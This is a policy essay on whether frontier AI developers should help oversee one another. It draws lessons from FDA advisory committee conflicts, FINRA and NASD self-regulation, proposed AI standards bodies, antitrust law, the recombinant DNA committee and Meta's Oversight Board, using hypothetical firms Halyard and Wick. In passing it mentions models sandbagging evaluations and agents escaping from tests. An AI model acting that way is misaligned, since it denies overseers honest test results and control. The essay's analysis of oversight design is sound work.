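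The FAA set up an independent board of safety and flight-test experts only after the crashes, to evaluate the redesigned software. A similar board might have helped much earlier if it had seen the full design, because somebody would probably have asked why a single faulty sensor could repeatedly push the nose down.

### Do experts with ties to a drug company vote for its drugs?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a looser form of participation. It has about 30 committees of outside experts, which it can consult before deciding whether to approve a drug. At a typical meeting, the company that makes the drug and FDA staff present their evidence, and the committee members ask questions and often vote, but the FDA makes the final decision. The company's employees don't vote, but some voting members have consulted for drug companies or own shares in them.

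The FDA checks advisory committee members' finances before each meeting and can exclude members with conflicts, or let them take part if it needs their expertise. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's investigative agency, GAO, examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. The FDA invited an average of 29 members to each. Across all 17 meetings, it excluded members 15 times, waived one financial conflict, and let members take part seven times despite a relationship that might make them look biased.

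Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, tested whether conflicts affect votes. They worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. They read the transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that at least one member or voting consultant had declared a conflict at 73% of them. They then chose one yes-or-no question about a drug from each of 76 meetings and removed the votes of everyone with a conflict. This made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but it never changed which side won.

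The study also compared members who attended the same meeting, so that votes for a good drug would not be mistaken for bias. Members with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug. Oddly, the link was clear for members with ties to a competitor but not for those with ties to the drug's own maker. Only 11 meetings could be used to test ties to the maker, so the study could easily have missed an effect. People who work with any drug company may also view the industry more favourably.

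Eight years later, a much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It reported its results as odds ratios. If 52% of members without financial ties vote for a drug, their odds of voting for it are 0.52 divided by 0.48, or about 1.08. An odds ratio of 1.49 would raise those odds to 1.61, or a 62% chance.

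| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a favourable vote, if it is 52% without ties | Approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 56% | 0.77 to 1.75 |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 62% | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 84% | 1.6 to 15 |

The intervals are rough calculations from the p-values Pham-Kanter reported. Pham-Kanter concluded that members with ties only to the sponsor were biased in its favour, while those with ties to several companies were not. The evidence for the first finding is reasonably good. The second is much less certain, because the interval for members with ties to several companies includes 1.49, the estimate for those with ties only to the sponsor.

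Even a real bias may seldom change a committee's decision. If two members of a twelve-person committee each become 10 percentage points more likely to vote yes, they add an average of 0.2 yes votes, which matters only when the vote is very close. But a much larger share of members can have conflicts. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of those who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

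It is also unclear whether the money changes anyone's mind. A company may hire an expert because that expert already likes its drug. Kyle and Camara point out in *Experts and Financial Ties* that experts with industry ties may also know more. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval, and expertise seemed to matter more than money.

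The best remedy depends on the cause. If payments change people's opinions, a waiting period before members join the board could help. If companies pay people who already agree with them, a waiting period would do little, and the board should instead look for members with a range of views.

Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties were linked to their votes. They found a much stronger pattern among members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Lurie and colleagues had found 32 cases in which a patient group testified after receiving money from a company that the meeting could affect. An AI review board that invited public comments would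 need to ask who had paid for each witness's work, as well as check its own members for conflicts of interest.

### Fewer drug meetings and new kinds of members

The FDA's advisory committees reviewed about half of new drugs in 2010 but only 6% in 2021, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

In April 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed. On the opioid committees, at least, those representatives had no vote, so the change mainly removed a source of information. In September, the head of the FDA's drug centre, George Tidmarsh, said he wanted to stop asking committees about individual drugs. Tidmarsh called the meetings redundant because the FDA had begun to publish the letters in which it rejects drugs, according to KFF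 Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* (2025). But the FDA sends those letters after it has made its decision, too late for outside experts to ask questions that might change it.

The FDA held 14 committee meetings in 2025, down from 38 the year before, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. Officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members, a job that career staff used to do. McKenzie (2026) reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* that the FDA went against three of seven committee recommendations that year, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. With only seven recommendations, there would be about a 9% chance of three or more disagreements even at the old rate.

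Meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap. In July, an FDA committee considered four peptides, small protein-like molecules that the agency had restricted three years earlier over safety concerns. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., favoured them. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that the panel included experts who promoted peptides. Narrow majorities voted to let specialised pharmacies make all four, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective, as Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*.

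The FDA had removed drug company representatives from its committees and then appointed people with a different reason to favour the products under review. An AI board could have the same problem if it had strict rules about developers' money but let a single politician choose its members.

Makary resigned in May 2026. In September, under an acting commissioner, the FDA (2026) began a national search for new committee members and described the committees as a cornerstone of its work. The acting commissioner then resigned too (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*), so it is hard to predict how much the FDA will use the committees.

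### What would have to be true of AI developers?

Nuclear operators' success is hard to attribute to one cause, but three conditions help explain why their arrangement worked better than Boeing's. The drug committees also met some of these conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Boeing | Drug committees | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Strongly | Weakly, since Airbus could gain orders | Weakly, since a competitor could sell more | Partly |
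| An independent regulator can check and overrule the reviewers | Yes | On paper, but the FAA lacked specialists and information | Yes, the FDA decides | In the EU, while the American system is mostly voluntary |
| Reviewers are safe from commercial pressure | Mostly | No | Mostly, though some have financial ties | Rarely on internal boards, more often among outside evaluators |

AI developers are to some extent exposed to each other's problems. Two weeks after the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A serious accident at any developer could lead to strict rules for all of them.

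But AI developers also compete for the same customers, which most nuclear utilities did not. In an extreme example, the Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after Anthropic's suspension appeared to benefit from a competitor's trouble. Suppose an accident at Halyard would cost Wick $2 million through stricter rules but bring it $5 million in new business. Wick would have no financial reason to help Halyard prevent it. An accident that killed many people might be bad enough to outweigh such gains, but developers would have to take that possibility seriously beforehand, and the nuclear industry founded INPO only after Three Mile Island.

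It may also be hard to tell whose AI model was responsible. Everyone knew which plant had melted its fuel, but if criminals used several models to plan an attack, each developer could blame the others. Governments could create some of the missing pressure with a shared insurance fund that every developer would pay into after a serious accident at any of them. Developers would then have a reason to ask how safe their competitors were. The fund would work less well for free models from abroad, whose developers could refuse to pay.

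The regulator is the condition that governments can change most directly. The EU's AI Office can demand information and fine developers, so it can back up private reviewers there. But the FAA also had strong legal powers, and they did little good when it did not understand what it was approving. An AI regulator needs its own specialists and the right to decide which parts of a model to examine. It should also not cut its inspections just because private reviews seem to be going well.

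Safety staff at an AI company are in much the same position as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Their employer controls their pay and promotion, and many own shares in the company. A company could protect them by letting an outside body approve their appointment and dismissal, and review any pay cut that follows an unwelcome finding. The 2024 panel's findings about Boeing suggest that rules against interference are not enough if managers still control pay.

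INPO avoids some of this pressure by using inspectors from other companies. AI developers would find this difficult to copy directly, because the inspectors would work for their competitors. But INPO mostly examines how people run a plant, while the reactor safeguards committee reviews designs. AI developers could also start with operations, by inspecting one another's protection against theft or monitoring of internal agents. An inspector could judge whether Halyard's alarms worked, and whether anyone responded to them, without learning how Halyard had trained Petrel.

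## Could an industry-funded standards body review frontier AI?

The nuclear operators' institute can embarrass its members but has no legal power over them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American stockbrokers, does have legal power. It writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel those that break the rules. In 2026, Google, the US Treasury Secretary and several AI executives backed plans for a similar body for frontier AI.

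### How brokers pay for their own overseer

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a government supervisor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, supervises FINRA. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*, FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, and Congress has generally required brokers to join such an organisation since 1983. A broker that FINRA expels may therefore have to leave the business.

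The securities industry pays FINRA's costs, but the SEC can add to FINRA's rules or delete them. A firm that objects to a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, as Mark Thomas explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

In July 2026, FINRA's board had 12 seats for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) shows that small and mid-size firms have their own industry seats, so the largest brokers cannot take them all. If all 23 governors vote, the industry governors and the chief executive have 11 votes and need only one public governor's vote for a majority.

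### The scandal behind the public seats

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), policed brokers and also ran the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq dealers, called market makers, quoted one price at which they would buy a stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but the SEC (1996) reported that market makers used only even eighths for many stocks. The gap between the two prices of those stocks was therefore at least 25 cents a share. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes lost at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been an eighth of a dollar.

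Some market makers harassed competitors who offered better prices. The NASD had known about such practices since at least 1990 but did not investigate them properly. In its order against the NASD, the SEC (1996) attributed the weak enforcement partly to the market makers' undue influence over the regulator.

The order required independent members from outside the industry to fill at least half the seats on the board and several important committees. It also gave the NASD's staff sole discretion over what to investigate and prosecute, and barred certain committees from deciding whether to start a disciplinary case. The staff's independence may have mattered more than the board seats, because a part-time board is unlikely to notice a case that nobody opened.

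FINRA now wants the industry to have a majority. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), it asked the SEC on 2 November to approve a board of 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive, so the industry governors could win any vote by themselves.

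The 1996 order requires at least half of the board, but not a majority, to come from outside the industry. The NASD had already planned a non-industry majority, according to a notice that the SEC (1996) published a month before the order. FINRA's new board would fall below half, so FINRA has also applied for relief from that part of the order.

FINRA argues that the board would make better use of industry expertise, that professional staff control enforcement, and that the NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, which removed some of the old conflicts. These are reasonable points, but brokers still fund FINRA and must follow its rules. If the SEC agrees to the change, an AI body that copied FINRA's board would start with the industry in charge.

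### From a white paper to a private plan

Thomas, a law graduate who has worked in government and at technology start-ups, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. A federal agency would supervise the FARO, and its board would combine independent directors and industry representatives. Any company with a frontier model would become a member. Google would define frontier models initially by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and later by their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

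Before releasing a substantially new model, a member would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework. Auditors would check once a year whether that was true. The auditors might later have to examine the models themselves, but only once good standards existed.

Google's conditions for the audits would limit what a reviewer could learn. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, which might not include the logs that contained Halyard's 60 refusals. Companies could plan repairs before the report became final, and the report would go confidentially to the FARO. Manheim and colleagues, by contrast, want an audit report to describe a failure even after the company has fixed it.

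*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body that would test models more directly. Developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough.

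Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it (carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). It was still unclear who would fund the regulator or what tests it would use. Meanwhile, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, had both praised Hassabis's plan.

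The federal plan then stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies had decided to continue without the government. They tentatively called their organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. In late September the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive, and nobody had set out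 the authority's enforcement powers. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

| Plan | Government supervisor | What happens before a release | Can a frontier developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | The developer attests that it followed its own framework | No |
| Hassabis, July | The federal government | The body tests the model | Yes at first, no later |
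| Treasury, July | The SEC | Undecided | Undecided |
| Standards Authority, September | None | The developer follows the authority's testing standards | Yes, unless a law or contract says otherwise |

As described in September, the Standards Authority would set testing standards and certify auditors, much like the audit standards board that Manheim and colleagues proposed. It might not be a review board, because somebody else would still have to decide whether Petrel's results were good enough.

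### What each part of Thomas's design is meant to prevent

Thomas's own design would give that job to the new body. A developer could not deploy a model, even for internal use, until it had passed the body's safety tests. Every frontier developer would have to join, and each part of the design addresses a way in which such an organisation could fail:

| Part | Failure it should prevent | Remaining weakness |
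|---|---|---|
| Elected industry seats | One developer pushes for rules that hurt only its competitors | A few members can trade votes |
| Independent majority | Developers outvote everyone else | Independent governors may depend on developers for facts |
| Approval of candidates by both groups | Developers choose friendly "independents", or ignore hostile ones | Either group can block every candidate |
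| Committee of company safety officers | Managers bury a warning | Developers still pay the officers |
| Seconded staff | Rules fall behind the technology | Engineers may favour their employer's methods |
| Levy on computing providers | A developer threatens to withhold money | Some providers also build frontier models |
| Supervisor that can step in | The body writes a minimal set of rules and stops | Politicians may control the supervisor |

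Suppose the board has nine independent governors and six from the industry. Under an ordinary majority rule, filling a vacant seat would take eight votes, so the industry governors would need only two independents to elect their candidate. Thomas would require a majority of each group, at least five of the nine independents and four of the six industry governors.

This protects the independents' seats from a takeover, but three industry governors could now block every candidate. If they kept doing this until three independents had left, each group would have six votes. The rules should let departing governors stay until someone replaces them, or allow an outsider to fill a seat after a deadline. Thomas would let the supervisor veto candidates but not choose them.

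Thomas and Hassabis disagree about who should hold the independent seats. Hassabis wants leading technical experts. Thomas thinks the governors need judgement and political skill, and should be more like activist investors than famous scientists, because staff will draft the rules and run the tests. A mixture seems best, because governors need little technical knowledge to ask why Petrel's score was so low, but rather more to judge Halyard's explanation of how it checked for sandbagging.

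The safety officers would work for the developers but meet as a committee that could contact the board directly. Those who signed off on tests might also need a licence from the body. An officer at Halyard who approved a false result could then be barred from the same job elsewhere, and one who refused could turn to colleagues outside the company for support. Boeing's employees had little such support when they acted for the aviation regulator. Even with licensing, Halyard could still give a smaller bonus to an officer who refused.

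Under Thomas's proposal, companies would lend engineers only to the committees that draft rules. Permanent staff would examine the developers, and the staff who designed the tests would be separate from those who enforced the rules. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, so the body would need a large and dependable income.

The levy on computing providers would supply the money. If customers spent $50 billion a year on computing from American providers, a levy of 0.4% would raise $200 million. Halyard would indirectly pay at most $10 million if it bought 5% of that computing. If four developers split the bill equally instead, each would pay $50 million, and any of them could threaten the salaries of 50 engineers by leaving. The levy would also collect money from foreign developers that used American data centres. It would have to cover the computing that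 a company like Google does on its own machines, or the largest developers might pay the least.

Even with enough money and good staff, the body might prefer to do as little as possible. Thomas bases the remedy on two existing regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's self-regulatory body to propose a standard, but it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response. The SEC can change a self-regulatory body's rules directly. A regulator supervising the AI standards body could do both. For example, it could ask for a rule on agents that escape from tests and impose its own if the body missed the deadline.

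The SEC has the most experience overseeing self-regulatory organisations, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge cyber and biological risks. Thomas would instead build the supervisor from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same advantages by letting it collect fees from industry, hire at market rates and skip the usual waiting periods for new rules. Thomas admits this but considers it unrealistic, because Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million but has repeatedly created self-regulatory organisations with such freedom. The argument is more about American politics than about safety, and it would be weaker in a country that could pay its regulators market rates.

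### An opt-in alternative

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 paper that warned about capture without corruption, proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Taking part would be voluntary. In return, certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that their customers caused by misusing their models.

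If Halyard expected such lawsuits to cost it $30 million a year, and certification cost $5 million, it would have a good reason to sign up. The offer would be less attractive to Wick, the start-up with $8 million in revenue. A court could order Wick to pay $30 million, but Wick would go bankrupt before it paid that much. Protection from lawsuits therefore appeals most to companies with substantial assets to lose, and a small developer with a dangerous model might not sign up.

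The bargain also removes one pressure for safety. If Halyard no longer fears being sued over misuse, the certifier has to demand at least as much care as that fear would have produced. Competition between private overseers could lead to better tests, but it could also help developers find a lenient overseer, so the government would supervise the overseers. Thomas's single compulsory body would prevent developers from choosing a lenient overseer, but if it set a bad standard, every developer would have to follow it.

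### Would the developers control it?

FINRA oversees thousands of firms, but an AI body might start with only a few members. In response to fears that these members would capture the body, Thomas argues that they compete with each other. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one member will usually want the body to enforce it.

That works when a rule restricts only Halyard, but less well when it burdens every developer, as a longer testing period would, because they would all gain from weakening it. The NASD's market makers were competitors, yet they followed a pricing convention that made investors pay more, and some punished those who broke it.

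The 2008 financial crisis damaged public trust in credit-rating agencies because they took payment from the companies whose investments they rated. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. A company unhappy with one agency could take its business to another. A single standards body would prevent that, but the auditors it certified could face the same pressure if developers chose and paid them. The body could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself.

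Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar AI companies from funding the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment instead. Even Thomas's levy might fail this standard, because AI developers and their customers would ultimately pay much of it. Funding from neutral sources is safer if it lasts, but a philanthropist can lose interest and Congress can cut a budget. A levy with limits set in law would at least be hard for one company to withdraw.

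Large developers could also shape the rules before smaller ones join. Thomas expects early members to gain an advantage in setting norms that would probably last, and offers this as a reason to join, but it also gives Wick a reason to worry. Wick's model falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Wick would have neither a review nor a vote. If the body later replaced this threshold with tests of models' abilities, Wick would have to follow rules that its larger competitors had written.

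Thomas would let the supervisor set the threshold for this reason, while Hassabis would reserve board seats for representatives of open-source AI. As another safeguard, the founding rules could expire after two years unless the enlarged board renewed them. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises the concern that Google is helping to define which AI problems deserve a special regulator. Renewal votes might not fix this, because they would cover existing rules, such as one about viruses, and might never cover a harm that the founders left out of the body's remit.

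### What happens to a developer that says no?

Without legal backing, the Standards Authority would have few ways to punish a company. It could publish a critical finding, withdraw a certificate or expel a member, but Halyard could still release Petrel. It would also have no power over a company that never joined.

Supporters of a voluntary start can point out that brokers operated for decades without a general duty to join a self-regulatory body. The Washington Examiner article suggests that an AI body could start the same way, building its tests and learning what works before Congress makes membership compulsory. But the NASD failed even though it was registered with the SEC and had a legal duty to enforce securities law. If a private AI authority had no supervisor, nobody could order it to reform as the SEC could with the NASD.

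Thomas suggests some intermediate steps. Once its own experts had approved the body's standards, the government could refuse to buy AI models from companies that did not follow them. If Halyard earned $300 million a year from federal agencies, losing that revenue would matter more to it than a critical report. The policy would matter much less to a company with no government customers, although banks and insurers could set similar conditions.

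The body would also need the government's help with security. It would see unreleased models from every leading laboratory, so Nguyen and colleagues expect it to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Its findings, such as a reliable way to get past Petrel's safeguards, could be national security secrets. Google would have staff hold security clearances where necessary, which only the government can grant. A body that works without the government may have to leave out some of the most important tests or get them from someone else.

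### Can a private body block a product?

Giving the body legal force would solve some of these problems but create a constitutional one. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts limit how far Congress can hand public power to private organisations. The Cato Institute points out that if a law required certification before release, an ostensibly private decision could determine whether a company may sell a product worth billions of dollars.

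A case about FINRA shows where the legal limit on an industry-funded body's power might lie. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled two to one that FINRA's fast-track attempt to expel Alpine Securities was probably unlawful, because the firm could be expelled before the SEC could review the decision (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues*, 2025). The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, would have stopped the whole proceeding. According to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*, he thought FINRA used significant executive power throughout such cases without enough SEC review.

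For an AI body, the safest course would be to make a refusal provisional until the supervisor confirmed it. If the body rejected Petrel, for example, the supervisor could have ten days to examine the reasons before the decision took effect, and would use its own authority to hold the release in the meantime. Thomas also wants the supervisor to approve every rule. But a supervisor that reviews everything needs its own experts, and the proposals favour a private body partly because the government has too few. Without those experts, the supervisor's approval would mean little, as happened when the aviation regulator approved the 737 MAX.

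The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that FINRA exercises executive authority although its officials were not appointed in the way the Constitution requires. This objection is especially awkward for Thomas's design. Because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas wants a board whose members only the board can remove. That protection from politics could persuade a court that the board has too much public power.

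Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, sees a serious case for delegation because the government lacks expertise and moves slowly. But he considers that case incomplete, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (August 2026). Self-regulation has repeatedly failed, and its supporters may underestimate the constitutional barriers. A body that only tested models and advised the government would face fewer legal doubts, and the government could still block a release on its advice.

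### When does safety cooperation become collusion?

A standards body brings competitors together to discuss their products, which raises antitrust concerns. The legal risk depends on what they agree to do. If Halyard and its competitors adopt the same test for dangerous knowledge of viruses, each can still decide when to release a model and what to charge. If they agree to delay their releases by six months, customers lose the benefit of competition during that time, even if the delay makes everyone safer.

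The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Several executives can support the same policy without agreeing to follow it, but the threat of a long case could still lead a company's lawyers to keep its safety staff away from meetings.

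Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could learn from such guidance which discussions are low-risk, but it would not necessarily stop a private lawsuit.

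Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government special powers over industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt from antitrust liability. An exemption would be most useful for Hassabis's idea of a coordinated slowdown, which is hard to describe as anything but an agreement between competitors. It would also need strict limits, because developers could otherwise use a safety meeting to delay a cheaper competitor or protect their prices, much as Nasdaq's dealers protected their 25-cent spreads.

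Some precautions would help with or without an exemption. The body's own staff could collect confidential plans from each developer separately, and a government lawyer could attend joint meetings. Independent governors could decide on any delay without the industry governors in the room. Developers would still have to explain the technical evidence, but they would not need to tell one another their launch dates.

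## Does developer participation make oversight more legitimate?

A standards body could have good tests, a steady income and legal force, and still fail because people do not accept its decisions. A decision is legitimate when the people it binds and the people it affects accept it as rightful, even if some of them wanted a different result. A decision about Petrel binds only Halyard, but it also affects biologists whose questions the filter blocks and everyone who could catch a virus.

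The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished legitimacy that comes from who is heard (input) from legitimacy that comes from good results (output). Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput, which depends on how fairly and openly the process runs in between. Giving developers a vote on a review board could help or hurt all three:

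| Source | How a developer's vote could help | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Developers know that somebody put their case | Other affected people see that companies have a vote and they do not |
| Throughput | The board makes fewer basic technical mistakes | Outsiders suspect that members trade favours |
| Output | Engineers can carry out the board's conditions | The conditions may be too weak |

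Suppose an engineer from Wick has a vote on Petrel's board. If the board rejects Petrel, Halyard cannot easily complain that no one on the board had trained a model, though it may complain that a competitor voted. If the board approves Petrel, a newspaper can report that one AI company helped another sell a model with knowledge of dangerous viruses. The engineer's vote makes a rejection easier for developers to accept, but it also makes the public less likely to accept an approval. For a board that approves most models, public distrust would be the main problem.

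A developer's vote can reduce trust in a board even if it doesn't change the decision. Votes by members with financial ties seldom changed a drug committee's verdict, but they gave critics a reason to distrust it. A new board is especially vulnerable to such distrust because it has no results to point to yet. Google's 2019 council collapsed over its membership before it had advised on anything.

### When biologists reviewed their own field

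Biologists faced this problem in 1974, when a group of them asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up an advisory committee. The NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that October.

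Official sources explain the committee's origin in two ways. NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* attributes it to public concern about safety, while the National Library of Medicine's *NIH Director's Advisory Committee meets to discuss recombinant DNA guidelines* attributes it to concern among prominent molecular biologists. The biologists' request supports the second explanation and helps explain why critics thought the profession was judging itself.

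In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to discuss the risks. *Asilomar Goes Underground* reports that they concentrated on the conditions for proceeding with the research rather than on whether to proceed, and that some scientists who were not there disagreed with this aim. A review of Petrel would be similarly narrow if Halyard and the board agreed in advance to discuss only which safeguards to add.

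NIH held a public hearing on its proposed guidelines in 1976. Roy Curtiss, a leading scientist in the field, pointed out that people might think researchers had a vested interest in the rules, and suggested consulting other disciplines and civic groups. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* cites the historian Susan Wright, who sorted the critics into three groups. One group thought the experiments were spreading before anyone knew enough about the risks, another worried that privately funded laboratories would not have to follow the guidelines, and a third wanted the public to be better represented. After hearing these objections, NIH issued guidelines much like the ones its scientific experts had recommended.

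The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, paused recombinant DNA experiments and appointed nine citizens to a review board. They met for five months and cross-examined experts for and against the research, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. The citizens then recommended letting the research continue with some extra precautions, which the city wrote into law in 1977. Their recommendation was close to what the scientists wanted, but the citizens had no experiments of their own to protect.

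*Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the Cambridge debate, usually remembered as a confrontation between scientists and the public, had a more lasting effect in turning a question of national research policy into one of local public health. If so, the citizens' board changed who had authority over the research more than it changed the research itself.

### What changed when non-scientists joined?

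Joseph Califano, the US health secretary, ordered NIH to add non-scientists to its own committee. Several scientists protested, including Paul Berg, who had organised the Asilomar conference. They feared that laypeople would not understand the science, according to the National Library of Medicine. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that on 29 December 1978 the committee gained 14 members, six of them not biologists. Under the revised procedure, the committee discussed proposals and public comments in open session, and the NIH director made the final decision.

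These changes clearly improved input and throughput legitimacy, but their effect on output legitimacy is harder to identify. The 1978 guidelines that required broader membership also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes coordinated efforts by NIH and a European organisation of molecular biologists to relax the American rules. The new members joined after NIH released the guidelines, so they cannot have caused the change in the rules.

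The rules continued to loosen after they joined. In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain of bacteria that about 80% of studies used. In 1982, however, NIH accepted the committee's recommendation to keep the guidelines mandatory.

A sceptic could conclude that biologists got the rules they wanted while the laypeople made those rules look democratic. Another possible explanation is better evidence about safety. By 1982, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, so a well-informed layperson might have voted to relax the rules too. The best way to choose between these explanations would be to look at decisions on which the lay members and the biologists disagreed.

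The committee later reviewed experiments that transferred genes into people. In 1996, NIH proposed replacing the 25-member committee with a body of six to ten members, and received 71 written comments (Federal Register, 1996). According to a later NIH notice, the agency cited public opinion in revising its plan. It would keep the committee but cut it to 15 members and end its power to approve individual experiments, although members would still discuss novel ones. The decision to keep this public forum without the approval power suggests that people valued the committee for more than its verdicts.

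### What can Meta's Oversight Board teach AI companies?

Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on the company's social networks, offers more recent evidence. Meta created and pays for the board but has limited its own control over it. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Suzanne Nossel, a member of the board, draws on that experience to assess what AI oversight would need. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. A company can similarly bind itself before it has a profitable product to defend.

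In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two other members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), list the conditions they think frontier developers should accept. The board's funding should be irrevocable. Its members should come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. The board should publish its reasons, and the company should have to respond publicly to both the board's binding decisions and its recommendations.

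Meta has put money into an irrevocable trust that secures the board's operations through 2028, according to Carozza in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. The company therefore cannot withdraw the money after a ruling it dislikes, but an irrevocable trust does not by itself oblige Meta to add more money later. Members who hope the board will continue after 2028 still have a reason to care what Meta thinks of them. Funding from several contributors, or a longer commitment, would reduce that pressure.

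The board can make binding decisions only on whether a particular post stays up or comes down, and it had issued more than 200 of these by July 2026. On broader policy, it can only make recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos think this structure would transfer well to AI because the problem of how to constrain a powerful private company is the same. But an outsider can read a disputed post and judge the ruling, whereas hardly anyone outside Halyard can examine the evidence about Petrel.

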